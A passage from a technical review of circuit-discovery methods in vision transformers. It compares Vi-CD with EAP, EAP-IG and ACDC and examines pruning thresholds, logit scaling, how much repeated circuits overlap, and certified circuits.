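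A gradient can also be zero for an edge that matters. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It computes the gradient at several blends of the two inputs and takes the average. If $e$ and $\tilde e$ are the embedded versions of the original and the altered input, the score is

$$(\tilde z_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(\tilde e + \tfrac{k}{m}(e-\tilde e)\Big).$$

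Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$ steps, which takes about five times as many gradient computations as EAP but far fewer runs than patching each edge.

The three methods differ in the example with heads P and Q, where each head outputs 4 for a zebra and 0 without one, and block G caps their sum at 4. On the zebra photograph the sum is 8, so a small change in either head has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and EAP scores both edges zero. Suppose that the outputs of P and Q rise in proportion as the inpainted image blends into the original. With five steps, the sums are 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8. The gradient of the logit is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the others, an average of 0.4, so EAP-IG gives each edge a score of 1.6 in absolute value. EAP would discard both edges, EAP-IG would probably keep both, and a search that tests one edge at a time keeps one. If image models contain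 much redundancy of this kind, EAP-IG will need larger circuits than Vi-CD to reach the same accuracy.

### The comparison on both models

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, with EAP-IG using 3, 5 and 10 steps, and with removing edges at random. All the methods searched the same graph, and the gradient methods scored edges by their effect on the target logit. The researchers measured faithfulness by classification accuracy on images of the target class.

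On the supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. EAP-IG needed far more edges to do as well, and the number of steps made little difference. EAP was hardly better than random removal at any size. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD again found small, accurate circuits, while the other methods had low accuracy until they kept a much larger share of the edges. Overall, Żukowska and colleagues describe Vi-CD's circuits as about ten times smaller than EAP-IG circuits of similar accuracy. Because ten times 10% of the edges is the whole graph, a tenfold difference at near-perfect accuracy would mean that either Vi-CD needs well below 10% of the edges or EAP-IG needs nearly all of them.

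The paper doesn't make clear how many classes the comparison covers. The main text refers to circuits for each ImageNet class, which would mean 1,000 classes, but the appendix lists pruning thresholds for only 20: the ten Imagenette classes, zebra, tabby cat and eight dog breeds. It is also unclear how OpenCLIP classifies images. The results caption mentions a linear probe, which normally means a classifier fitted to labelled images, but the appendix describes a classifier built from text embeddings, with no such fitting. This matters for comparing the two kinds of training, because a probe fitted to ImageNet labels would make the contrastive model's readout partly supervised.

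Vi-CD's advantage over EAP-IG could come from more accurate measurements, from repeating them as the network shrinks, or from both. To find out, one could patch each edge in the full network, rank the edges by their true effects and keep the best ones. This would remove gradient estimation error but still score every edge separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) directly patched all 32,491 edges of GPT-2, so the method is feasible for a graph of 2,041 edges. Hanna and colleagues made a similar comparison on six language tasks. EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's on many of them, but circuits based on the true effects sometimes beat both, so estimation error accounts for at least some of the difference in language models.

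A circuit's quality also depends on how the method selects edges. Keeping the highest-scoring edges can leave fragments, such as an edge into a head whose outgoing edges were all removed. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search instead because it gave more faithful circuits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also found that language-model circuits improved when the selection kept the edges connected, and that EAP-IG gained more than a related gradient method on one of two tasks. If the baselines for Vi-CD took only the highest-scoring edges, a better selection rule would narrow the tenfold gap.

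### Similar results in language models

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues published an independent comparison of ACDC and EAP-IG on the copying task and the five language models mentioned earlier. They ran ACDC, then used EAP-IG to find a circuit with the same number of edges. They also looked for the smallest EAP-IG circuit that reached at least half of the full model's accuracy.

| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same size | Larger EAP-IG circuit: size relative to ACDC | Larger EAP-IG circuit: accuracy |
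|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 24% | 1.5 times | 36% |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 15% | 2 times | 49% |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 9% | 3 times | 58% |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 6% | 3 times | 58% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 2% | 5 times | 60% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG needs 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC for comparable faithfulness. But even with the extra edges, EAP-IG's circuits were less accurate than ACDC's, by more than 25 percentage points in the four larger models. Matching ACDC's accuracy would take still more edges, so it is plausible that EAP-IG needs ten times as many as ACDC in vision transformers.

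The comparison favours ACDC in one respect, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC's thresholds to balance size and accuracy well, then required EAP-IG to work at the resulting sizes. EAP-IG is still a serious competitor, and they note that a version of it had the best average score on the MIB benchmark. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also found that EAP's circuits performed much worse than ACDC's at the same size, so the advantage of testing edges one at a time does not seem to be limited to image models or to Vi-CD's implementation.

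### What accuracy on one class can show

A high score in Vi-CD's test means that the circuit correctly classifies pictures of its class. A circuit passes on a zebra photograph if its zebra logit exceeds those of the other 999 classes, which requires some discrimination. But a circuit that output "zebra" for every picture would also score 100%. The same circuit would score zero on Andrade and Konkle's measure for AlexNet, which subtracts the rate of false alarms on other classes.

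False alarms are a realistic possibility. Suppose that, in the full model, general signs of a four-legged animal add 4 to the logits of both zebra and horse, stripes add 5 to zebra, and a plain coat adds 5 to horse. The search uses only zebra photographs and measures only the zebra logit, so it keeps the edges for animal shape and stripes but not those for a plain coat. On a horse photograph, the full model gives horse 9 and zebra 4. The circuit still detects the animal shape, but the edges that identify the plain coat carry values from a picture without a horse, so zebra and horse tie at 4 and a small difference elsewhere decides the answer.

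To measure the zebra circuit's false-alarm rate, researchers would run it on photographs of horses, dogs and churches, each with its own inpainted partner, and count how often it outputs "zebra". Żukowska and colleagues come closer to this when they combine the circuits of two classes and test the result on pictures of both. That shows whether the combined circuit can tell the two classes apart, but not how often either circuit alone gives a false alarm.

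The accuracy scores also need a baseline. If a circuit has no edges, every component receives only inpainted values, and the output is the full model's answer for the inpainted image. That answer can still be correct, since a model might recognise a putting green and answer "golf ball" after the ball has gone. The faithfulness formula of the MIB benchmark, which Hanna and colleagues also use, corrects for this by dividing the circuit's gain over the empty circuit by the full model's gain. This lowers the scores of weak circuits much more than those of near-perfect ones. If the full model scores 100% on the original photographs and 20% on the inpainted ones, a circuit with 95% accuracy gets a corrected score of 0.94, while one with 30% gets 0.13.

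Random removal gives a rough check on whether the inpainted images alone can produce the right answer, because a random circuit with very few edges is almost empty. The weaker methods have low accuracy on OpenCLIP, which suggests that the images alone seldom do so in that model. An average over classes could still hide exceptions such as golf balls or parachutes, which appear in very typical settings.

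Even when the empty circuit fails, a circuit's success may depend heavily on the background. Suppose that on an inpainted savannah the logits are 9 for lion and 8 for zebra, so the model answers "lion". A circuit that adds 2 to the zebra logit changes the answer to "zebra". The same circuit would fail on an inpainted car park where zebra starts at 3 and the leading class is at 9. Using inpainted pairs excludes edges that carry only background information from the circuit, but that information still reaches the output through the patched edges.

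Nauen and colleagues provide evidence that inpainted backgrounds contain useful clues. They tested a ViT-B on ImageNet objects pasted into the centre of inpainted backgrounds. With 56-pixel objects, accuracy was 37.9% on the object's own background and 14.0% on a random one. With 112-pixel objects, it was 64.7% and 46.3%. The difference may partly arise because a random background points to the wrong class, and these images come from a different dataset from the pairs used for Vi-CD. But the original setting clearly helps the model even when the object has been removed and the gap filled in. A Vi-CD circuit may therefore be enough to recognise a zebra on the savannah but not in a car park. Pasting the same zebras onto unrelated backgrounds, and using those backgrounds as the inpainted partners, would show how much of the accuracy depends on the setting.

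## Choosing the pruning threshold for each class

The pruning threshold affects both the size and accuracy of a Vi-CD circuit. If it is very low, the search keeps nearly every edge, and if it is too high, the circuit no longer recognises its class. Żukowska and colleagues chose a threshold for each class in each model. For tench and zebra, the supervised ViT-B's thresholds are about 50 and 120 times OpenCLIP's. Most of this gap probably comes from the units of the logits, so it is weak evidence of how the two models recognise either class.

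### One search at two thresholds

Suppose six edges, A to F, affect the zebra logit. A, B and C carry information about stripes. A supplies 4 points and B and C supply 2 each, but the component that receives them caps their sum at 4. D, E and F add 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 points. The rest of the model adds 6, so the full zebra logit is 12. The horse logit is always 10.5, and a patched edge contributes nothing. The search tests the edges in alphabetical order and removes an edge if doing so lowers the zebra logit by less than the threshold.

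| Edge tested | Drop in zebra logit | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | remove | remove |
| B | 2 | keep | keep |
| C | 2 | keep | keep |
| D | 0.9 | keep | remove |
| E | 0.6 | remove | remove |
| F | 0.5 | remove | remove |
| Final zebra logit | | 10.9 | 10.0 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the circuit consists of B, C and D and still predicts "zebra". At 1.0, it also loses D and predicts "horse". Removing D, E or F alone reduces zebra's lead by at most 0.9 points, but removing all three reduces it by 2.0, which is more than the original lead of 1.5.

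Now suppose the search runs from F to A with a threshold of 0.7. It removes F and E and keeps D, as before. It then removes C and B without lowering the logit, because A can supply all 4 points alone, and it has to keep A. The resulting circuit has two edges, A and D, instead of three, with the same final logit of 10.9. It shares only D with the other circuit, a Jaccard similarity of 1/4. The order of testing can therefore change both how many edges a circuit has and which ones, even when the threshold and the accuracy are the same.

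Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting the researcher chooses. They normally tested higher-numbered heads first, but got better results on one task by starting with the lower-numbered ones. *LAWFUL* (2026) prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit, which in this example would almost certainly be the one with A. Its threshold also limits the total loss to a share of a baseline score, so small losses cannot add up to more than the researcher intended.

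In ACDC, the method that Vi-CD adapts, the threshold limits how much each removal can increase the KL divergence from the full model, but these increases can add up. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small language model that completes documentation for computer code, with 1,377 edges in its graph. With a threshold of 0.005, the circuit kept 258 edges and its KL divergence was 0.33. On average, it put the correct completion 0.58 logits ahead of the wrong ones, compared with 0.48 for the full model. With a threshold of 0.095, the circuit kept 34 edges and its divergence was 1.2, more than twelve times the limit for a single removal. The correct completion was then 1.7 logits behind the wrong ones on average. The 34-edge circuit still closely resembled one that researchers had found by hand, so a high threshold can identify the important components even when the circuit can no longer do the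 task.

### The thresholds for 20 classes

Żukowska and colleagues wanted circuits with as few edges as possible that retained more than 80% of the model's performance. The full model classifies every photograph in the search correctly, so this means more than 80% accuracy on those photographs. They do not explain how they weighed a smaller circuit against accuracy above that level.

One sentence in the appendix reverses the removal rule. This is almost certainly a mistake, because a circuit made of the least influential edges could hardly be so small and so accurate.

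The ViT-B thresholds run from 0.0164 for miniature poodle to 0.0715 for garbage truck. They all fit an evenly spaced grid with steps of about 0.002, which suggests a sweep of roughly 50 values up to 0.1. The appendix describes sweeps of 15 values for comparing two pruning scores, but the ViT-B thresholds do not fit a 15-value grid over the same range.

There is no obvious pattern in which classes got high thresholds. The ten Imagenette classes, which are easy to tell apart, average 0.048, and the eight dog breeds outside Imagenette average 0.043. The three poodle classes, which look much alike, have thresholds of 0.0388 (toy), 0.0164 (miniature) and 0.0633 (standard). Some of this variation may come from the search, since a slightly different sequence of removals can change whether a circuit passes.

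OpenCLIP's thresholds range from 0.000457 to 0.00100 and look less carefully tuned. Nearly all the values for zebra, tabby cat and the eight dog breeds are 0.000457, although the ViT-B values for the same classes differ by a factor of almost four. Separate tuning would probably not produce so many identical values, so Żukowska and colleagues may have used one value for the whole group. If so, some of these OpenCLIP circuits could be larger than necessary, and differences in circuit size between the models would partly reflect how finely their thresholds were tuned.

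Tench has the highest OpenCLIP threshold, 0.00100, which is also the highest of the 15 values swept for that model. If the search for class thresholds also stopped there, a higher threshold might have given tench a smaller circuit that met the requirement.

### Logits in different units

| Class | ViT-B threshold | OpenCLIP threshold | Ratio | OpenCLIP threshold × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 0.0511 | 0.00100 | 51 | 0.100 |
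| Zebra | 0.0551 | 0.000457 | 121 | 0.0457 |

OpenCLIP's thresholds are smaller than ViT-B's, probably because its logits were computed without CLIP's learned scale, which Żukowska and colleagues do not mention. The scale is typically about 100, according to OpenCLIP's documentation page *zero shot classification*, and exactly 100 in the code for *CLIP’s Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2026). Without it, every change in a logit is a hundredth as large, so an equally strict threshold must be too. Multiplying OpenCLIP's thresholds by 100 puts them in about the same range as ViT-B's.

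The 15-value sweeps support this explanation. One set used the change in the target logit as the pruning score, and the other used the KL divergence. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c\,(\delta_c - \bar\delta)^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, $\delta_c$ is the change in its logit and $\bar\delta$ is the average change, weighted by the probabilities. The changes enter as squares, so logits that are 100 times smaller should give divergences roughly 10,000 times smaller. The highest thresholds in the sweeps differ by these same factors. For the target logit they are 0.1 in ViT-B and 0.001 in OpenCLIP, and for the KL divergence they are 0.2 and 0.00002.

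A rough calculation makes it even more likely that the scale is missing. If the cosine is 0.30 for zebra and 0.15 for each of the other 999 classes, the probability of zebra without the scale is only 0.12%, and a circuit that scored zebra no higher than the other classes would have a KL divergence of 0.000012. With a scale of 100, the probability is 99.97% and the same failure gives a divergence of 6.9. A sweep that stops at 0.00002 is therefore reasonable without the scale, but with it even the loosest threshold would be extremely strict. Printing a few of the OpenCLIP logits would show whether the scale was applied.

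Scale cannot be the whole explanation, because a single scale factor would give every class the same ratio. At an OpenCLIP threshold of 0.000457, the ratio would be 36 for miniature poodle and 139 for standard poodle. How strict a threshold is also depends on the margin, the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. A loss of 0.05 is negligible when the zebra class leads by 10 logits, but ten such losses would eliminate a lead of 0.5. Żukowska and colleagues do not report typical margins or logits.

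The raw thresholds don't show which model's is looser, but dividing each by the average margin for its class would remove the units and make them comparable. If zebra's average margin were 5 in ViT-B and 0.06 in OpenCLIP, the thresholds would be 1.1% and 0.8% of the margin, so ViT-B's would be slightly looser. If the margin in OpenCLIP were only 0.03, its threshold would be 1.5% of the margin, making it looser than ViT-B's.

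One could also divide the threshold by the drop in the zebra logit from the original photograph to the inpainted one. This drop is the combined effect of all the edges, so the threshold would become the largest fraction of that effect that could be lost by removing a single edge. Neither correction would guarantee equal accuracy, because losses can still accumulate differently, but both would show whether one search was stricter than the other.

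### Target logit or KL divergence

Żukowska and colleagues chose the target logit because they consider it more closely aligned with the model's decision. They also argue that comparing whole distributions suits image classifiers less well than language models, which predict from a fixed vocabulary. This second reason is weak, since both of their models also predict from a fixed list, the same 1,000 ImageNet classes.

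The first reason is also open to doubt. A search based on the target logit can keep edges that do not matter, as well as miss edges whose removal lets another class's logit exceed the target's. If removing an edge lowers all 1,000 logits by 1, the prediction and the probabilities stay the same and the KL divergence is zero, but the target logit drops by far more than any threshold in the table, so the search keeps the edge.

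A drawback of the KL divergence is that it depends on the model's confidence. Suppose that removing an edge lowers the zebra logit by 0.1 and changes nothing else. If the model gave zebra a probability of 60%, the divergence is about 0.0012, but at 99% it is only about 0.00005. On pictures the model classifies with high confidence, a search based on the KL divergence can therefore discard many edges before the divergence rises much. The margin would avoid both problems, because it includes the strongest rival class and doesn't flatten out as the model becomes more confident.

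In language models, Conmy and colleagues found the KL divergence more reliable overall. They measured how well ACDC recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the model had to choose which of two people a sentence referred to, ACDC scored 0.87 with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the difference between the two names' logits. On the documentation task, it scored 0.98 and 0.97, respectively.

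They also tried a rule that removes an edge if doing so changes the score only slightly, however far the circuit has already moved from the full model. On the task with two names, this did even worse than the ordinary logit difference. Vi-CD appears to use this kind of rule, although Żukowska and colleagues don't specify whether a rise in the target logit counts as a change. The result may not carry over to image models, where the score is a single logit, but it is a reason to test the choice of rule carefully.

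Żukowska and colleagues compared the two scores on both models, with 15 thresholds for each combination and 128 photographs per search. They plot the accuracy and size of the circuits for each class but give no averages or written conclusion. In the text they call these class circuits, but in the caption they refer to circuits for typographic attacks, in which words added to a picture mislead the model. The comparison is therefore weak support for either score.

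If OpenCLIP's logits lacked the scale, the test also put the KL divergence at a disadvantage. Each of the 1,000 classes would have a probability of about 0.1%, so the zebra logit would count for only a thousandth of the score. Removing an edge that lowers the zebra cosine by 0.01 would produce a divergence of about 0.00000005. Removing an edge that leaves the zebra cosine unchanged but raises half the others by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01 would produce about 0.00005, which is 1,000 times as high, even though each removal reduces zebra's lead over any other class by at most 0.01. A search with this score would mostly preserve the logits of classes that are not in the picture.

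### Separate thresholds or a single one

The main reason to tune the threshold for each class is that a value that works for one class can fail for another. In ViT-B, miniature poodle needed a threshold of 0.0164 to meet the requirement with a small circuit. Garbage truck's threshold of 0.0715 is more than four times as high and would probably leave miniature poodle's circuit with too few edges. Using 0.0164 for all 20 classes would probably meet the requirement, but many circuits would then contain unnecessary edges.

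A single value looks more practical for OpenCLIP, since its lowest threshold already works for most classes. Żukowska and colleagues used one value, 0.0004, for every circuit in that model that had to distinguish two classes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues chose one threshold for each language model, using a control set of prompts, and applied it to every other set so that differences between the resulting circuits could not come from different thresholds. They first discarded every threshold for which another gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the full model. Among the rest, they required at least 80% of the model's accuracy and a KL divergence below 0.5, and a person made the final choice. They used separate prompts for choosing the threshold and for the final test. A shared threshold suits their experiment because every set of prompts poses the same copying task. ImageNet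 classes differ much more, so a shared threshold would probably cause larger differences in accuracy between them.

Żukowska and colleagues do not describe a separate set of photographs for choosing thresholds. They selected circuits by accuracy and then reported accuracy as the measure of success, so their figures may be too high. With 128 photographs, a circuit whose true accuracy is 76% has about a one in seven chance of scoring above 80%. A researcher who tries dozens of thresholds and takes the highest one that passes will tend to pick circuits that scored above their true accuracy. The error is probably only a few percentage points, which is too little to explain Vi-CD's lead over the gradient methods. The error matters more for a class whose circuit only just passes.

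Even a tuned threshold does not ensure that a new search will find an accurate enough circuit. Before combining the circuits of two classes, Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches per class on different photographs and kept only the circuits with more than 80% accuracy. They do not report how many they discarded. If they discarded many, the combined circuits would reflect the method's best results.

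Circuit size is also sensitive to the threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the values immediately above and below their chosen threshold, a range of about 6.3-fold, and the number of edges changed by a factor of two to three. In Pythia-410m, it fell from 5,949 to 3,444 and then to 2,073. The circuits' performance on other sets of prompts changed much less, by at most 5.5 percentage points per step. If ViT-B behaves similarly, the fourfold range of its class thresholds could change the size of a circuit by a factor of about two. Differences in circuit size between classes are then hard to interpret, because they may come from the classes or from the thresholds. Repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select would at least make the choice of borderline edges less arbitrary.

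It would be fairer to compare the sizes of class circuits that perform equally well. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares methods in language models by the number of edges each needs to recover 90% of the full model's accuracy. Zhang similarly compares class circuits only after matching how closely they reproduce the full model's decisions. For Vi-CD, researchers could plot each class's accuracy on new photographs against the share of edges kept, then find the share needed to reach 80%, 90% and 95%. If the zebra circuit needed fewer edges than the tench circuit at all three levels, the result would not depend on a particular cut-off.

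Such curves take a lot of computation because each point needs a new search. With 2,041 edges and 128 photographs, testing 50 thresholds means running at least 13 million images through the model for one class, and 261 million for all 20.

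## Overlap between classes and variation between repeated runs

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD circuits by their shared edges. In OpenCLIP, related classes have more similar circuits than unrelated ones. But repeated searches for the same class return different circuits, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. A difference between the zebra and horse circuits therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between zebra circuits from repeated searches.

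### Related classes

The OpenCLIP circuit for Pembroke corgi shares many more edges with the circuit for Cardigan corgi than with those for revolver or tench. The revolver circuit is closest to those for rifle and assault rifle and has little in common with the circuits for animals. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that the model reuses connections for classes that look alike or are related in meaning. The two corgis look alike and are also related in meaning, so comparing them can't show which matters more. Comparing standard poodle with Mexican hairless would be a better test, because both are dogs but one has a thick curly coat and the other has almost no hair.

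Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for each class and looked only at the most reliable edges, those that appeared in all 20. Dog breeds again shared more of these edges with one another than with unrelated classes.

Circuit size could still explain part of the pattern. The two corgi classes have the same pruning threshold in OpenCLIP, while the threshold for tench is more than twice as high, which probably makes its circuit smaller. Suppose each corgi circuit has 200 edges and they share 150. Their union has 250 edges, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6. If the tench circuit has 100 edges, all of which are also in the Pembroke circuit, the similarity between those two circuits is only 0.5.

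*Circuit Condensation* avoids this problem by also reporting containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one includes. On a task where language models choose between two names, pairs of circuits from different random seeds had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.53 but a median containment of 0.93, so they differed mainly because one circuit had extra edges. The same measure would show whether the tench circuit uses different edges from the corgi circuits or just fewer of the same edges.

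### The overlap expected by chance

The formula for chance overlap given earlier follows from two probabilities. If two circuits each keep a random share $p$ of the same graph, an edge belongs to both with probability $p^2$ and to at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. The expected Jaccard similarity is therefore about

$$J \approx \frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

Strictly, this is a ratio of two averages rather than the average of the ratio, but the difference is negligible in a graph with thousands of edges. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) uses the same approximation for sets of model parameters. If the circuits keep different shares, $p$ and $q$, the formula becomes $pq/(p+q-pq)$.

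| Share kept by each circuit | Edges in Vi-CD's graph | Jaccard similarity by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 102 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 204 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 510 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1,021 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 1,531 | 0.60 |
| 89% | 1,816 | 0.80 |

Accurate circuits in the supervised ViT-B keep fewer than 10% of the edges, so random circuits of the same size would have a similarity of at most about 0.05. A similarity of 0.6 between accurate circuits is therefore strong evidence that they agree, whereas circuits that each kept three quarters of the edges would reach about 0.6 by chance.

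The similarity expected by chance also depends on the size of the graph. Two random circuits of 200 edges have an expected similarity of 0.05 in Vi-CD's graph of 2,041 edges, but only 0.003 in a GPT-2 Small graph of 32,491 edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compared thousands of GPT-2 Small circuits extracted with different settings. Their median size was 200 edges. Their average similarity was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level, but half of all pairs had a similarity of 0.04 or less.

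A high similarity can also be close to chance. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), repeated extractions from the same language model had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse models in that study, random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77, presumably because there were few candidates. In *Circuit Condensation*, by contrast, a similarity of 0.76 on one task was 45 times the chance level.

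Random circuits are a weak baseline for the overlap between class circuits. Some edges may matter for almost any photograph, for instance because they carry information about contours, and the circuits for unrelated classes such as tench and church would share them. The overlap between unrelated classes is therefore a stricter baseline. The corgi result meets it, although circuit size may have affected the comparison.

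### Twenty searches for the same class

To measure stability, Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches for each of the ten Imagenette classes, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time. If two circuits have the same number of edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 means that each shares 75% of its edges with the other, and a similarity of 0.8 means that each shares 89%.

They also counted how often each edge appeared and found that 34.5% of "all edges" were present in at least 90% of the runs for a class. "All edges" probably means the edges that appeared in at least one run, not every edge in the graph. If it meant the whole graph, 704 edges would meet the 90% threshold, and the average circuit would have to contain at least 634 edges, or 31% of the graph, but ViT-B's circuits keep less than 10%.

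If so, the stable edges make up much more than a third of a typical circuit. Suppose 100 edges appear at least once, 35 of them in every run and each of the other 65 in a random fifth of the runs. The average circuit has 48 edges, and 73% of them are stable. Two such circuits share about 38 edges and have a similarity of 0.64, which is within the reported range.

In both ViT-B and OpenCLIP, edges from attention heads to later attention layers and MLP blocks are the least stable. Most of them appeared in fewer than half of the runs. One possible reason is that a layer has twelve heads but only one MLP block, so a head is more likely than an MLP block to have a substitute that does similar work.

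Larger samples gave more consistent circuits. Żukowska and colleagues repeated the 20 searches with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 photographs, and the average similarity rose at every step. A small part of this increase may come from samples sharing photographs. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per class, too few for 20 separate samples of 128. Two random samples of 128 have about 13 photographs in common, while two samples of 8 rarely share any.

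### Circuits for two classes at once

If the tench and church circuits contain what the model needs to recognise each class, a circuit combining the edges of both should be able to distinguish tench from churches. Żukowska and colleagues tested this in OpenCLIP for every pair of Imagenette classes. For each pair, they formed eight combined circuits, ran them on photographs of both classes and compared them with random circuits of similar size. They conclude that the combined circuits can distinguish the two classes without further training.

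A union can pass this test even if neither of its circuits passes alone. In the earlier example, the zebra circuit left zebra and horse tied at 4 on a photograph of a horse. The horse circuit adds the missing edges for a plain coat, and the union gives horse 9 and zebra 4. Merging the two corgi circuits would be a harder test than merging the circuits of two very different Imagenette classes.

Żukowska and colleagues also searched for two-class circuits directly. They ran eight searches per pair, with half of the photographs from each class, and checked whether each edge had appeared in earlier circuits for only the first class, only the second, both or neither. Edges that had appeared for both classes were the largest group for every pair. The researchers take this as a sign that the model distinguishes two classes with the same connections it uses to recognise each one.

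The experiment's design favours this result because the comparison pools the edges from all of a class's runs, which makes an edge more likely to count as shared. In the example with 100 edges, the pool is twice as large as the average circuit.

The search itself may also favour shared edges, because it probably averages the change in the logit over all the photographs. Suppose removing an edge lowers the tench logit by 0.0006 on photographs of tench but has no effect on photographs of churches. The average drop is 0.0003, which is below the threshold of 0.0004, so the search removes the edge. An edge with an effect of 0.0006 on both kinds of photograph stays. The two-class circuit will therefore be missing some edges that matter for only one class.

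Even so, Vi-CD's circuits are class-specific only in the sense that the search for each one used photographs of one class and measured that class's logit. The graph has only about two edges per ImageNet class, far too few for each class to have its own set, so circuits for different classes would have to share edges. If every class had a circuit with 10% of the edges, the average edge would belong to 100 of the 1,000 circuits.

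Two classes can also use the same edge for different purposes. An edge carries a vector of 768 numbers for each image patch, enough to transmit information about both stripes and fur. Two circuits with identical edges could therefore recognise their classes from different information, and comparing their edges would not show the difference.

### Redundancy in the model or noise in the search

Żukowska and colleagues give two explanations for the variation between runs. In their discussion, they attribute it to redundancy, because several overlapping sets of edges can do the same job and each search finds one of them. In the appendix, they attribute it to randomness in the search, where a small difference in one choice can lead to larger differences later.

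Redundancy alone would not make the runs differ. If Vi-CD always tests the edges in the same order, it should keep the same edge from each interchangeable pair in every run, unless something else changes the test results.

The choice of photographs can change which edges the search keeps. Suppose that the threshold is 0.05 and that removing an edge lowers the logit by 0.045 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between photographs. With a perfect measurement, the search would always remove the edge. With 8 photographs, it would keep the edge by mistake in about 44% of runs, compared with 29% for 128 photographs and 6% for 1,000. If the edge has a substitute, keeping it may also allow the search to remove the substitute, so one borderline decision can change several edges.

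In language models, some of the variation comes from the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) extracted circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts. Circuits found with a new way of scoring edges agreed across samples at least as well as those from EAP-IG, and often better, with similar faithfulness. The models and prompts were the same for both methods, so the improvement must come from the scoring.

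Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small can use different circuits for different versions of one task. Two groups of sentence templates for the same grammatical task produced circuits with almost no overlap. Image models could likewise use different circuits for different kinds of photographs of one class. If a model recognises a zebra in close-up by its stripes and a distant herd by the animals' shape, the circuit found will depend on how many pictures of each kind are in the sample. This mix would vary less between larger samples, so the finding that circuits become more stable as sample size increases fits this explanation as well as it fits simple measurement error.

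The June 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that different circuits can be equivalent. They extracted circuits for the same copying task from prompts with common and rare words.

| Model | Similarity, same set of words | Similarity, different sets of words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 |
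| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Repeating the search with new prompts from the same set of words changed the circuits almost as much as switching to a different set. But the circuits were on average 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on prompts from another run with the same set of words as on prompts from their own run. In the small networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to use two separate mechanisms, circuits for different mechanisms had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same mechanism. Edges specific to one mechanism did not help with the other. Testing each of two circuits on the other circuit's inputs is therefore more informative than counting the edges they share.

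The language models' copying circuits probably share some edges that the task requires and differ in others that are interchangeable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed any one of these circuits and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to 0.44% or less. If the model had contained a second complete and independent circuit, accuracy should have stayed higher. Żukowska and colleagues do not report this test for their class circuits. Removing one zebra circuit and checking whether ViT-B still recognises zebras would show whether the model has another complete circuit for them.

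Mahale found much less agreement between circuits. Two GPT-2 Small circuits completing the same sentences were both right or both wrong 60% of the time, hardly more often than expected from their individual accuracies. However, those circuits came from searches with different scores, ablation methods and size limits, and many were too small to do the task well. Vi-CD's repeated runs differed only in the photographs used, so they are more like the repeated searches by Bayat Makou and colleagues.

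There is no accepted standard for how similar repeated circuits should be. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples of the data. In their language-model experiments, the average was 0.56. Vi-CD's similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 are higher but still fall short of the proposed threshold.

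Combining several runs can improve accuracy, which rose by about five percentage points when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in at least two of their three runs. Żukowska and colleagues already have 20 circuits per class, so they could try the same approach without new searches.

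## Certifying which components belong to a class circuit

Keeping the edges that recur across several runs makes a circuit less arbitrary, but it does not guarantee that another run would find the same ones. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of voting into a procedure with a proof. It works with any extraction method and certifies the components that appear in almost every run. In convolutional networks, the certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and scored higher, but in a ViT-B/16, accuracy hardly changed.

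### Voting over random subsets of the images

The procedure starts with a set of example images for one class, such as 50 photographs of zebras:

1. Delete each photograph at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the extraction method on the photographs that remain and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments) and count how often each component appears.
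4. Certify a component as part of the circuit if its probability of selection is above a confidence threshold $\tau$, and certify it as outside the circuit if its probability of exclusion is above $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.

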